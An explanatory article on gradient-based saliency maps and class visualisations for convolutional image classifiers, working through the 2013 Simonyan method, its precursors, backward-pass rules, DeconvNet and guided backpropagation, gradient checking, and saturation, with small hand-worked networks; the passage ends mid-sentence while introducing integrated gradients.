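# Gradient-based saliency maps and class visualisations for convolutional networks

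## What the two methods compute and where they came from

Saliency maps and class visualisations are images that show how an image classifier's output depends on its input. Both are computed using the gradient of the classifier's score for a class with respect to the pixels of the input image. A saliency map marks the pixels in a particular photograph where a small change would alter the score for a given class the most. A class visualisation is made for a class as a whole, starting from a blank image and repeatedly changing the pixels in the direction that raises the score. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman set out both methods in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) while working in the Visual Geometry Group at the University of Oxford.

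In 2012, a convolutional network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet classification benchmark with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Researchers now had classifiers that worked very well, but they had little idea why. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wrote that without this understanding, developing better models comes down to trial and error.

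### From pixels to class scores

The network receives a colour image as an array of numbers, three per pixel (red, green and blue). An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. The network passes this array through a series of layers, each of which computes a new array from the previous one.

A convolutional layer applies filters, which are small grids of weights. It slides each filter across its input and, at every position, multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The sum is large where the local patch resembles the filter's pattern, so the output, called a feature map, records where in the image that pattern occurs. A function called ReLU, max(0, x), then replaces every negative value with zero. Some layers also pool. The common version, max pooling, shrinks the map by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. Filters in the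 first layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and filters in later layers respond to larger arrangements of these.

The last few layers are fully connected: each unit takes a weighted sum of everything in the layer before. The final one has a unit for each class, and the number that this unit gives for an image I is the class score S_c(I), also called a logit. The score has no fixed scale and can be negative. To get probabilities, the softmax function exponentiates every score and divides by the total:

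P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_k exp(S_k)

Scores of 5, 3 and 1 for three classes, for example, become posteriors of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. A class's posterior can rise because its own score goes up or because the other scores go down. Both of the 2013 methods use the score S_c, which doesn't have this ambiguity.

The Stanford CS231n course notes, *Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition*, describe the whole network as one differentiable function from raw pixels to class scores. The gradient methods require very little of the network beyond this.

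### Differentiating with respect to the image

A derivative is the rate at which an output changes when one input changes slightly. A gradient is the list of such rates, one for each input. Take a toy "network" with two pixels, x and y, and the score

S = 3 · max(0, 2x − y)

At x = 1 and y = 0.5, the score is 4.5. Increasing x by 0.01 raises the score to 4.56, a rate of 6, and increasing y by 0.01 lowers it to 4.47, a rate of −3. The gradient with respect to the image is (6, −3). A saliency map keeps only the magnitudes, 6 and 3, so it ranks pixel x above pixel y.

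Training also uses derivatives, but it takes them with respect to the weights (here 3, 2 and −1) and holds the image fixed. For instance, the derivative of S with respect to the weight 2 is 3x, which equals 3 at this image. Training differentiates a loss, which measures how wrong the network is on labelled examples, whereas the visualisation methods differentiate the score of a class that the user picks. An optimiser then uses the derivatives of the loss to change the weights. The input gradient shows how the network's output would change if the image changed, with the weights held fixed.

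Both computations use back-propagation, which applies the chain rule one layer at a time from the output backwards. Back-propagation already computes derivatives for the values in every intermediate layer to get those for the weights, so extending it to the pixels takes hardly any extra programming. A single backward pass gives the rates for all 150,528 numbers in the example above, whereas measuring them by nudging would take a separate run of the network for each number.

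Simonyan and colleagues use the gradient to address two questions. The first is which pixels of a given image affect the score of a given class. A single gradient, computed at that image, shows this for small changes to the pixels. The second is what kind of image the network scores highly for a class. A single gradient describes how the score changes only near the image where it is computed, so the method changes the image in many steps and computes a new gradient at each.

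It is easy to forget that a gradient describes only the effect of small changes. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the standard textbook account, in which a pixel with a large gradient is one where a small change would most change the prediction, and then describes this as a pixel the network is "looking at". That description goes beyond the meaning of a derivative to make a claim about how the network arrives at its answer, which needs separate evidence.

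### The network and data of the 2013 paper

All the pictures in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* come from a single network. Simonyan and colleagues trained it on data from the 2013 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC-2013), which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The network has five convolutional layers, the first with 64 filters and the others with 256 each, followed by three fully connected layers with 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 outputs. It resembles the Krizhevsky network of 2012 but is narrower, and its training added a step that blanked out random parts of the images.

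On the validation set, the network's highest-scoring class was wrong for 39.7% of images (the top-1 error), and the correct class was missing from its top five for 17.7% (the top-5 error). Krizhevsky's group had reported 40.7% and 18.2% for a single network, so this was a good classifier for its time.

Simonyan and colleagues drew the paper's saliency maps for randomly selected test images, each time using the class that the network scored highest, whether or not it was correct. With a top-1 error rate near 40%, one would expect about two in five such maps to be for a wrong class. The method is meant to describe the network rather than the photograph, so this is not a defect, but a viewer who assumes every map shows where the object is will sometimes be misled.

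The evidence is also fairly thin by later standards. The paper shows visualisations for twelve classes, including dumbbell, dalmatian, lemon and ostrich, and readers judge by eye whether they look right. Its only quantitative test of the saliency maps is an object-localisation contest, which measures whether the maps help to find objects. The paper doesn't test how well the maps reflect the network's workings.

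### Earlier work on saliency and explanation

The general idea is much older than deep networks. Sensitivity analysis is the study of how a network's output responds to its input. *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods* (2022) traces it to work in the 1960s on how disturbances to the weights and inputs of self-learning systems lead to misclassification.

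The phrase "saliency map" was in use for neural networks by 1995. In *Visualization of neural networks using saliency maps*, Mørch, Kjems and colleagues (1995) wanted to interpret networks trained on brain scans, where there are far more inputs than examples. They defined the saliency of an input as the change in the cost function, the network's total error on its training set, caused by removing that input. The term "saliency" came from Optimal Brain Damage, a method by Le Cun, Denker and Solla that estimates the saliency of individual weights to prune the unimportant ones.

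Following the definition exactly would mean deleting each input in turn, retraining the network and recording the new error. With 34,863 active voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels) per scan, this was infeasible, so Mørch and colleagues made two approximations. They ignored retraining, reasoning that when neighbouring voxels are highly correlated, losing one barely changes the best weights. They then replaced the exact change in cost with the first terms of its Taylor expansion, a series that estimates a function near a point from its derivatives there. The first-order term alone gave maps almost identical to the exact ones, and the fit improved as the number of inputs grew. However, the "exact" maps also left out retraining, so the comparison supports the second approximation but provides little evidence about the first.

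They tested the method on two sets of 64 PET scans, each from eight people scanned eight times. In one set, the subjects made rapid eye movements at different rates, and the network learned to predict the rate. The largest cluster of salient voxels was in the visual cortex, in agreement with other analyses of the same data. In the other set, the subjects either rested or did a finger-movement task, and the map highlighted the primary sensory-motor cortex. These results are encouraging because they match what one would expect from anatomy alone.

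A Mørch map sums over the whole training set, so there is one map per trained network, and it describes the network's error, whereas a 2013 map describes the network's score for a class. The Mørch map also estimates the effect of deleting an input altogether, so its first-order term multiplies a derivative by the size of what is removed, while the 2013 map uses the derivative alone. Simonyan and colleagues do not cite the Mørch paper, and the shared name does not prove that one method grew out of the other. Neither use of the term is about human gaze, unlike the saliency maps of Itti and colleagues (1998). According to *Deep neural network loses attention to adversarial images* (2021), those maps record how conspicuous each location in the visual field is and so help to guide attention.

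The closer precursor is *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009), which the 2013 paper credits with a similar technique. Baehrens and colleagues first objected that existing methods ranked features for a whole dataset at once. Their example is a set of points in a plane, where the positive class fills a right-angled triangle. Both coordinates matter equally over the whole dataset, but near either of the two shorter sides the classification depends almost entirely on one coordinate. A global ranking hides this because it averages over all the points.

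Their remedy for a two-class problem is the explanation vector, the gradient of the model's probability p for the positive class at one data point x₀:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x), evaluated at x = x₀

The sign of each entry shows whether the probability rises or falls when that feature increases slightly, and the absolute value shows how strongly. In one test, Baehrens and colleagues used 16-by-16-pixel images of handwritten twos and eights. Their classifier, a support vector machine, produces no probabilities, so they fitted a second, smoother classifier to imitate it and differentiated that. The two classifiers disagreed on 2% of test digits. For several of the twos, the vector showed the missing strokes that would turn the digit into an eight. Baehrens and colleagues also moved digits step by step along their vectors to see what the digits became. This was a modest forerunner of class visualisation,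 though they kept to the original direction throughout and some of the eights never turned into twos.

In their most persuasive test, they trained a model on 2,000 compounds to predict whether a substance causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures, then computed explanation vectors for 4,512 other compounds. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten known to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract toxicity came at the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. The gradients for individual compounds also reflected a known exception. Epoxides, one of the harmful groups, had positive gradients in almost all the non-steroid compounds that contained them but gradients just below zero in steroids, which chemists already knew to be immune to their effect.

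Baehrens and colleagues acknowledged that where the probability is flat or at its maximum, the gradient is zero and so is the explanation vector, even though some features plainly matter. Second derivatives can still reveal which direction is important at a maximum, but not on a flat stretch.

### What the 2013 paper added

The gradient was already used as a local explanation before 2013, and the term "saliency map" already existed. Erhan and colleagues had also shown in 2009 that an input could be optimised to excite a chosen unit, using networks trained without labels. *SmoothGrad* (2017) credits the input-gradient map jointly to Baehrens, Simonyan and Erhan.

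Simonyan and colleagues showed that optimising the input works at scale, producing recognisable pictures from a large convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They claimed that, to their knowledge, they were the first to do so. Labels also make the method easier to apply, because a supervised classifier has a known output unit for every class. In a network trained without labels, someone must first find which unit responds to a class such as cats, and Le and colleagues needed a separate set of annotated images to do this in 2012.

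They also used the local gradient to make a practical saliency map for convolutional networks. The map has one value per pixel, can be computed for any image and any class with one backward pass, and needs no training data beyond image labels. Unlike Baehrens and colleagues, they differentiated the class score rather than a probability, so the scores of other classes do not enter the map. They then used the maps to locate objects, which the network had not been trained to do.

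Simonyan and colleagues also analysed the deconvolutional network, which Zeiler and Fergus had used to run a feature map's activity back through the layers and reconstruct the input pattern that excited it. They found that at convolutional and max-pooling layers it does the same arithmetic as back-propagation. The two methods differ only at ReLU layers, where back-propagation blocks the returning signal wherever the unit's input was negative on the forward pass, while the deconvolutional network blocks it wherever the returning signal is itself negative. They conclude in the 2013 paper that gradient methods generalise the deconvolutional network, since one can take the gradient of any unit in any layer, including a class score. Gradient methods do apply more widely, but because of the different rule at ReLU, a deconvolutional reconstruction is closely related to the gradient rather than a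 special case of it.

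## Computing a saliency map for one image

The idea behind a saliency map is simplest for a classifier whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels, and Simonyan and colleagues begin with that case. Write the image I as one long list of numbers. A linear score for class c is

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

where w_c holds one weight for each number in the image, the dot product multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and b_c is a constant. Raising one number by 0.01 changes the score by 0.01 times its weight, whatever the rest of the image looks like. The sizes of the weights therefore rank the pixels by their influence on the score, and the ranking is the same for every image.

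A convolutional network has no fixed ranking of this kind, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Close to a particular image I₀, however, a linear function can approximate the score. The first-order Taylor expansion uses only the score and its slope at I₀:

S_c(I) ≈ S_c(I₀) + w · (I − I₀), where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I = I₀

Gathering the constants into b = S_c(I₀) − w · I₀ turns this back into w · I + b. The weights w are now the input gradient at I₀, so a different photograph gives different weights. A saliency map displays the sizes of these weights. Simonyan and colleagues also describe the pixels with large values as the ones that need to change least to affect the score most.

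### A network with three pixels

A network with three pixels and three hidden units is small enough to work through by hand:

S = 3h₁ + 2h₂ − h₃

h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 3)

h₃ = ReLU(x₃)

At the image x = (1, 1, 1), the three ReLUs receive 1, −1 and 1. They output 1, 0 and 1, so the score is 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. A small change to any pixel leaves unit h₂ off, so near this image the score is 3(2x₁ − x₂) − x₃ = 6x₁ − 3x₂ − x₃. The gradient is (6, −3, −1) and the saliency map is (6, 3, 1).

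The linear formula is exact here until a unit switches on or off. With the other two pixels held at 1, it stays exact for any x₃ between 0 and 2. If x₃ rises from 1 to 3, the formula predicts that the score will drop by 2, to 0, but the true score is 3 + 2 − 3 = 2, the same as before. The score falls to 1 at x₃ = 2, where h₂ switches on, and then rises back to 2. At the new image (1, 1, 3) the gradient is (6, −1, 1), so the derivative for the third pixel has changed sign.

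A network for photographs has hundreds of thousands of ReLUs, and some of them will usually be close to switching on or off. Its linear approximation will therefore probably become inaccurate after much smaller changes than in this example.

### The procedure

For a colour photograph and a trained network, the steps are:

1. Preprocess the photograph in the same way as the training images.
2. Run a forward pass in evaluation mode and keep the values in every layer.
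3. Choose a class c.
4. Run a backward pass from S_c to the input, with the weights fixed.
5. Take the absolute value of every number in the result.
6. At each pixel, keep the largest of the three colour values.
7. Scale the values to a brightness range and display them.

Steps 5 and 6 together give the formula for the map's value in row i and column j:

M_ij = max(|w_ij,red|, |w_ij,green|, |w_ij,blue|)

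Preprocessing differs between networks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus resized the shorter side of each image to 256 pixels, cropped the central square, subtracted the mean training image and then cut out regions of 224 by 224 pixels. The pretrained network ResNet-18 also takes 224-by-224 images, but according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*, each colour channel must be normalised by subtracting the ImageNet mean and dividing by the ImageNet standard deviation. If this step is skipped, the network still produces a score and a gradient without an error message, but for an image unlike those it was trained on.

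Subtracting a mean doesn't change the gradient, but if a channel is divided by a standard deviation σ, the computed derivative must also be divided by σ to give the derivative with respect to the original pixel value. This correction hardly changes how the map looks if the three channels have similar σ, but it is needed to report gradient sizes in ordinary pixel units. The map has the size and framing of the preprocessed image, so one has to reverse the crop and resize before laying it over the original photograph.

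Evaluation mode matters because some layers behave differently in training. In training mode, for example, batch normalisation standardises each channel using the mean and standard deviation of the current mini-batch, the group of images the network is processing together. The score and saliency map for one photograph then depend on the other photographs in the batch. In evaluation mode, the layer uses stored averages instead.

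The choice of class depends on the question, and the highest-scoring class is the natural one for studying the answer the network gave. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a network classified an octopus as an eel with a probability of 70%, and the map is for "eel". A map for another class needs only another backward pass, since the stored forward pass remains valid. The chapter's recipe includes an instruction to set all other classes to zero. This applies to the list of numbers that starts the backward pass, not to the scores, which stay unchanged. The list has a 1 for class c and a 0 for every other class.

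### Choices in turning the gradient into a picture

The gradient has three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour channel, but the map shows only one brightness per pixel, so whoever makes the map must choose what to discard. *SmoothGrad* calls the choice of colours "surprisingly nuanced" and reports that it can greatly change the impression a map gives.

**Sign.** A positive derivative means that raising the pixel value raises the score. On MNIST, a dataset of white handwritten digits on black, this means that more white at that pixel makes the class more likely. In photographs, the sign can depend on whether the object is lighter or darker than its background. A network that recognises balls may have negative derivatives on a dark ball against a bright background and positive ones on a white ball against a dark background, though both mark the ball. SmoothGrad reports that absolute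 values give clearer maps on ImageNet, and suggests this as a possible reason. However, absolute values hide which direction of change helps the class. In the three-pixel example, the map (6, 3, 1) doesn't show that only the first pixel has a positive derivative. A signed map needs a colour scale centred on zero, with different colours for positive and negative values.

**Colour channels.** Simonyan and colleagues take the largest gradient magnitude across the colour channels, without giving a particular reason. *ConwayNet* (Cohen and Gilmore, 2026), a study of image classifiers with an added rule modelled on Conway's Game of Life, sums the magnitudes instead. The two methods can rank pixels differently. Suppose one pixel has magnitudes of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and another has 0.3 in all three channels. The maximum ranks the first pixel higher (0.5 to 0.3), but the sum ranks the second higher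 (0.9 to 0.7).

The maximum measures how much the score can change when a single colour value moves by a small fixed amount. The sum measures how much it can change when all three values move by that amount, each in the direction that raises the score. Adding the signed values first and then taking the absolute value measures the effect of making the pixel lighter or darker without changing the differences between its channels. A pixel with derivatives 0.4, −0.4 and 0 would then get a value of zero, although a change in its colour could affect the score quite a lot. A greyscale image has only one channel, so all three methods give the same result.

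**Extreme values.** A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest. If the largest is 50 times the typical value and the display runs from 0 to 255, a typical pixel gets a brightness of about 5, which looks black. The SmoothGrad paper recommends capping values at the 99th percentile, which affects about 500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224-by-224 map. This makes the map legible, but the capped pixels all end up equally bright, so it no longer shows how they rank. Keeping the uncapped values preserves that ranking.

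If each map is scaled separately so that its largest value appears white, a map with tiny gradients looks as vivid as one with large gradients. Brightness can still be compared within a map, but comparing it across maps requires a shared scale.

**Multiplying by the image.** Some methods multiply each derivative by the pixel's value before display. In a linear score, this product is the amount the pixel adds to the total, so multiplying makes sense if the map is meant to show contributions. It also tends to make the map sharper, but the SmoothGrad paper points out that the sharpness may come from the image, because a black-and-white edge there can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. Pixels with a value of zero never appear, so if zero encodes black, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background. With mean-subtracted inputs, the same is true of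 pixels that equal the mean.

### The backward pass, layer by layer

The backward pass starts with a gradient of 1 for the chosen class. Each layer receives the gradient of the score with respect to its output and converts it into the gradient with respect to its input. In the rules below, X_n is a layer's input, X_{n+1} is its output and f is the class score being differentiated. Simonyan and colleagues give the rules for the three main layer types.

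For a convolution with filter K, the rule is to convolve the returning gradient with a flipped copy of the filter, K̂:

∂f/∂X_n = ∂f/∂X_{n+1} ⋆ K̂

A one-dimensional example shows why the filter is flipped. Sliding the filter (2, −1) over three pixels gives y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = 2x₂ − x₃. Let g₁ and g₂ be the gradients returning to y₁ and y₂. Pixel x₁ affects only y₁, so it receives 2g₁. Pixel x₂ affects both outputs and receives −g₁ + 2g₂, and x₃ affects only y₂ and receives −g₂. Sliding the reversed filter (−1, 2) over the padded list (0, g₁, g₂, 0) gives the same three numbers. For an image, the filter is flipped both vertically and horizontally. In a fully connected layer, each input also receives the sum of the gradients of all the outputs it feeds, each multiplied by the connecting weight.

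For a ReLU, the gradient passes unchanged where the unit's input was positive on the forward pass, and becomes zero elsewhere:

∂f/∂X_n = ∂f/∂X_{n+1} · 1(X_n > 0)

The symbol 1(·) equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. A ReLU has no derivative at an input of exactly zero because it has a corner there, so the rule takes the derivative to be zero by convention.

For max pooling, the whole gradient goes to the position that supplied the maximum:

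∂f/∂X_n(s) = ∂f/∂X_{n+1}(p) · 1(s = argmax of X_n over Ω(p))

Here Ω(p) is the neighbourhood that the layer pooled to produce output p. For example, if a neighbourhood holds the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5 and the returning gradient is 4, the positions receive 0, 4 and 0. When neighbourhoods overlap, a position that holds the maximum of several neighbourhoods receives the sum of their gradients.

In the three-pixel network, the output layer passes back 3, 2 and −1 to h₁, h₂ and h₃. The ReLU inputs were 1, −1 and 1, so the middle value becomes zero and the other two pass through unchanged. Multiplying by the first-layer weights turns the 3 into 3 × (2, −1, 0) = (6, −3, 0) and the −1 into (0, 0, −1). These add up to (6, −3, −1), as before.

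The convolution rule uses only the weights, so it is the same for every image. In a network built from these layers, the photograph therefore affects the gradient only by determining which ReLUs are on and which positions hold the pooling maxima. A unit that is off contributes nothing to the map, even when a larger change would switch it on, as h₂ shows. This is one form of saturation, where a pixel can matter even though its local derivative is small.

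### DeconvNet and guided backpropagation

Two other methods send a signal back through the same layers but use a different rule at the ReLUs. One is the deconvolutional network (DeconvNet) of Zeiler and Fergus. They run a photograph forward, set every activation in a layer to zero except that of the chosen unit, and then repeat three operations until they reach the pixels. First they unpool, using a record from the forward pass (the "switches") to put each value back at the position of the maximum. Then they rectify, replacing negative values with zero, and finally they apply the flipped filters.

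They rectified because feature maps in the network are never negative after a ReLU, so a valid reconstruction of one shouldn't be negative either. This requirement is sensible for a reconstruction but not for a derivative, which has to be negative wherever increasing a value lowers the score.

Springenberg and colleagues introduced guided backpropagation in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It applies both conditions, as *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains: it sets the signal to zero if the unit was off on the forward pass or if the returning signal is negative. With X for the ReLU's forward input and R for the returning signal, the three rules give these results at x = (1, 1, 1):

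| Method | Condition for passing R | Signals after the ReLUs | Values at the pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-propagation | X > 0 | (3, 0, −1) | (6, −3, −1) |
| DeconvNet | R > 0 | (3, 2, 0) | (6, −1, 2) |
| Guided backpropagation | X > 0 and R > 0 | (3, 0, 0) | (6, −3, 0) |

All three rows start from a signal of 1. Zeiler and Fergus start from the unit's own activation, which only rescales the picture.

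DeconvNet gives the third pixel a value of 2, although a small increase in that pixel lowers the score. It discards the negative signal from h₃, which is active, and passes the positive signal from h₂, which is off. Guided backpropagation blocks both signals, so the third pixel gets a value of 0. The guided backpropagation map still contains a −3 because the last step multiplies by the first-layer weights, some of which are negative, and no ReLU follows.

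The *Saliency Maps* chapter is slightly confusing because it describes DeconvNet as recording which activations the forward pass set to zero, which is how back-propagation works. But the chapter's formula and numerical example use the correct DeconvNet rule.

The DeconvNet row is also the same, (6, −1, 2), for every image, because the DeconvNet's ReLU condition doesn't use the forward pass and this small network has no pooling. Normally, the pooling switches make a DeconvNet's result depend on the image. Springenberg and colleagues ran into this problem because their network had no max-pooling layers. They report that the DeconvNet doesn't always work well in such networks, whereas guided backpropagation, which uses the pattern of active ReLUs in place of switches, works "remarkably well".

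Guided backpropagation often produces the cleaner picture, but the Taylor argument no longer applies because its values are not derivatives of the score. In the SmoothGrad paper's comparison on 200 random images, it gave the sharpest maps of the methods tested but was prone to failure, especially on uniform backgrounds. It also seemed the worst at separating two objects of different classes in one image. The paper leaves the cause open. One plausible contributor is that the method discards negative signals at every ReLU, and evidence against a class helps distinguish it from others. The *Saliency Maps* chapter reports that guided backpropagation also failed a later test of whether maps depend on the trained model.

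### Differentiating the score or the posterior

The backward pass could equally start from the posterior P_c, the probability that softmax computes. To see what would change, take the logarithm of the softmax formula:

log P_c = S_c − log Σ_k exp(S_k)

The derivative of the last term is an average of all the classes' gradients, weighted by their posteriors. Since the derivative of log P_c is ∇P_c / P_c, multiplying through by P_c gives

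∇P_c = P_c (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k)

The posteriors add up to 1, so the bracket is the same as a sum over the other classes:

∇P_c = P_c Σ_{k≠c} P_k (∇S_c − ∇S_k)

When the network is confident in class c, every P_k in this sum is close to zero, so the gradient shrinks towards zero even if ∇S_c stays the same. The factor P_c in front also makes the gradient shrink when class c is very improbable.

We can add a second class with score T = h₃ to the three-pixel network. At (1, 1, 1), S = 2 and T = 1, the posterior of the first class is 0.73, and the gradient of T is (0, 0, 1). The gradient of the posterior is 0.73 × 0.27 × (6, −3, −2), or about (1.18, −0.59, −0.39). Adding a constant 6 to S raises the posterior to 0.999 and shrinks its gradient to about (0.005, −0.003, −0.002), but leaves the gradient of S at (6, −3, −1).

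Rescaling the map for display would hide the shrinkage, unless the posterior is so close to 1 that rounding errors interfere, but it would not hide the change in proportions. The third pixel now has a third of the first pixel's value rather than a sixth, because raising x₃ also raises the competing class's score. With 1,000 classes, a posterior map mixes in the gradients of the target class's closest competitors.

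An exercise in *Introduction to Computer Vision* is to work out what changes if one differentiates the probability rather than the score in a two-class network with a single output. The probability p is a sigmoid function of the score s, so the chain rule gives ∇p = p(1 − p)∇s. The factor p(1 − p) is the same for every pixel, so the two maps look identical after rescaling. This holds only for networks with one output.

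Like a posterior map, a map based on the training loss fades as the network becomes confident. This happens because the usual loss for one image is −log P_c, where c is the correct class, and its gradient is minus the bracket above. The *Saliency Maps* chapter introduces the method as a gradient of the loss function, but its recipe correctly differentiates the class score.

To find out why a network scores class c above class d, one can differentiate S_c − S_d. This difference equals log(P_c/P_d), and Cohen and Gilmore use this fact to rank a network's alternative classifications of a digit. In the example, the gradient of the difference is (6, −3, −2), and it doesn't shrink as the network's confidence rises.

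### Checking the gradient

A saliency map from faulty code can look perfectly reasonable, so it is worth checking the gradient against the network's actual output. The standard check uses finite differences. Choose a direction d in pixel space, move the image a small step ε each way along it, and compare

[S_c(I₀ + εd) − S_c(I₀ − εd)] / 2ε

with w · d. In the three-pixel network, moving x₁ to 1.01 gives a score of 2.06 and moving it to 0.99 gives 1.94. The difference, 0.12, divided by 0.02 is 6, which matches.

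Moving every pixel at once in a random direction tests the gradient with only two forward passes, whereas checking all 150,528 input values of a photograph one at a time would be slow. A mistake in any substantial part of the gradient will almost certainly show up, and a few random directions are usually enough.

The step has to be small enough not to switch units on or off. With ε = 2 on the third pixel, the scores are 2 and 3, and the formula gives −0.25 instead of −1. But a very small step magnifies rounding error. In 32-bit arithmetic, a score near 10 is stored in increments of about 0.000001. With ε = 0.00001, dividing by 2ε turns one such increment into an error of about 0.05, which can easily exceed the derivative. Cohen and Gilmore used that step size with 64-bit numbers, which have far finer increments.

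DeconvNet and guided backpropagation fail this check even when the code is correct, because they don't compute the derivative. The check is therefore useful for finding out which rule a piece of software applies.

Some correct gradients also fail the finite-difference check, at images where the score has a corner. At x₃ = 2 in the example, the slope is −1 on the left and +1 on the right. The finite difference gives their average, 0, while back-propagation gives −1 under the convention for ReLUs at zero. Comparing the slopes from a forward step and a backward step reveals the corner, because the two differ.

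Normalisation layers are a subtler source of error. Some of them compute statistics, such as a mean or a maximum, from the image itself. Changing a pixel then affects the output directly and also through the statistics. Code that treats the statistics as constants in the backward pass leaves out the second effect. (Batch normalisation in evaluation mode doesn't have this problem, as its stored averages really are constant.)

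Cohen and Gilmore ran a control experiment on this. The first layer of their convolutional network subtracts the median from each channel and divides by the largest deviation from it. They held both statistics fixed in the backward pass. This did not affect training, because the statistics depend on the image and not on any weight, but it changed the input gradient. Increasing an image's contrast by 10% increases every deviation by 10%, including the largest, so the layer's output stays the same. The exact gradient correctly gave a derivative of zero in that direction, but with fixed statistics the computed derivative of the layer's summed response was −9.0. In a random direction, the finite difference and the exact gradient both gave −2.86, while the gradient with fixed statistics gave −1.49.

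They then compared saliency maps on eight sets of small images of digits, letters, Japanese characters and clothing, using five trained networks and the first 1,000 test images per set. The exact-gradient and fixed-statistics maps differed in size by roughly half to three quarters, relative to the fixed-statistics map, but they ranked the pixels almost identically, with median rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.97 (1 would be perfect agreement). Average saliency was higher on the object than off it in 91–100% of images with the exact gradient and 83–100% with fixed statistics, although the average margin was smaller with the exact gradient.

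The finite-difference check gave less consistent results on these trained networks. For changes in contrast, the exact gradient matched almost perfectly, while the fixed-statistics gradient was off by 3.6 to 6.6 times the true value. In random directions neither matched well, with median errors of 7–36% for the exact gradient and 25–57% for the fixed-statistics gradient. On MNIST the exact gradient did worse than the fixed-statistics one. Cohen and Gilmore attribute this to ties. On MNIST, 70% of the positions share the same background value, so the median value is at a corner where no gradient can reproduce the finite difference.

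The test used one unusual architecture and simple images, so the close agreement in ranking may not carry over to other normalisation layers. In this test, holding the statistics fixed did little harm to a map that only ranks pixels, but it would have made the gradient a very poor predictor of how much the score would move when the contrast changed.

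## What a large or small gradient means

A gradient that passes the finite-difference check still describes only how the score responds to small changes. People who look at a saliency map often want to know something else, namely how much each pixel contributed to the score. A linear score with two pixels shows the difference:

S = 5x₁ + x₂

At x = (0.1, 2), the score is 2.5 and the gradient is (5, 1), so the first pixel is five times as bright on the map. A small change to the first pixel would move the score five times as much as the same change to the second, even though the first pixel contributes only 0.5 to the score and the second contributes 2.

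These two properties are usually called sensitivity and attribution, but researchers use the terms loosely. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines attribution as a feature value's contribution to the prediction, yet counts the plain gradient as an attribution method. In *OPTIMUS-Prime*, Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen (2026) infer from a high saliency value that the model probably relies on that region. This is often a reasonable guess, but a network can depend heavily on a pixel whose gradient is zero, and a pixel with a large gradient may contain no information about the class.

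### The two justifications in the 2013 paper

Simonyan and colleagues gave two reasons for treating gradient magnitude as importance. The first is that in a linear model, the size of a weight defines the importance of its pixel. As the example above shows, this is true only if importance means sensitivity. The size of a weight also depends on the units of the input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes a model designed for Fahrenheit and then adjusted to take Celsius. Its derivative becomes 1.8 times as large, although it makes the same prediction at the same temperature. This matters less for photographs, because all the pixels share a unit.

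The second reason is that the pixels with large derivatives need to change least to affect the score most, and that these pixels can be expected to lie on the object. The first claim nearly restates the definition of a derivative, because changing the score by a small amount δ using one pixel means changing that pixel by about δ/|w|, where w is the derivative of the score with respect to that pixel. The claim that these pixels lie on the object is an empirical guess about networks and photographs.

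The guess can fail because networks also use an object's surroundings. Wang and colleagues cite a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, and a saliency map of that network should highlight the snow. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) discusses a photograph of a cabbage butterfly in which the paper's own method also marks pixels on the leaf.

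### Saturation

The δ/|w| rule breaks down when the derivative is zero, since it then implies that no change to the pixel is large enough. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a network that has one pixel and one ReLU:

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Consider a network with one input x and the score 1 − ReLU(1 − x). At x = 2, the ReLU receives −1 and outputs 0, so the score is 1. A small change to x leaves the unit off, so the gradient is 0 and the saliency map is black. Yet setting x to 0 lowers the score to 1 − 1 = 0. The score rises with a slope of 1 until x reaches 1 and is flat from there on, so the derivative at x = 2 does not reflect the earlier rise.

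Differentiating the class score instead of the posterior doesn't help here, because the score itself is flat in this region. It only avoids the flattening that softmax causes.

Saturation can also hide redundant evidence. Consider

S = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂)

at x = (1, 1). The score is 1 and the gradient is (0, 0). Deleting either pixel leaves the score at 1, and deleting both brings it down to 0. Something similar could happen with a photograph of a cat in which either ear would be enough for the network. A dark region on a saliency map may therefore be one that the network ignores, or one that supplies more evidence than it needs.

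Sundararajan and colleagues turn this into a requirement for attribution methods. If an input differs from a baseline (a reference input) in only one feature, and the network's outputs for the two differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. They call this requirement "sensitivity". The name is confusing because the gradient measures sensitivity in the ordinary sense but violates the requirement.

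### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

One reply is to multiply the gradient by the image, as some of the maps described earlier do. In the linear example this gives the exact contributions, (0.5, 2). Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, explain the general case with a Taylor expansion:

S(x) − S(0) ≈ x · ∇S(x)

Gradient times input thus divides up the difference between the score at x and the score at an all-zero input. This works well if the slope at x is typical of the slopes between zero and x. In the saturated network, the slope at x isn't typical, and the product is 2 × 0 = 0, so the method fails in the same way as the gradient.

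Sundararajan and colleagues' method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance each pixel has moved:

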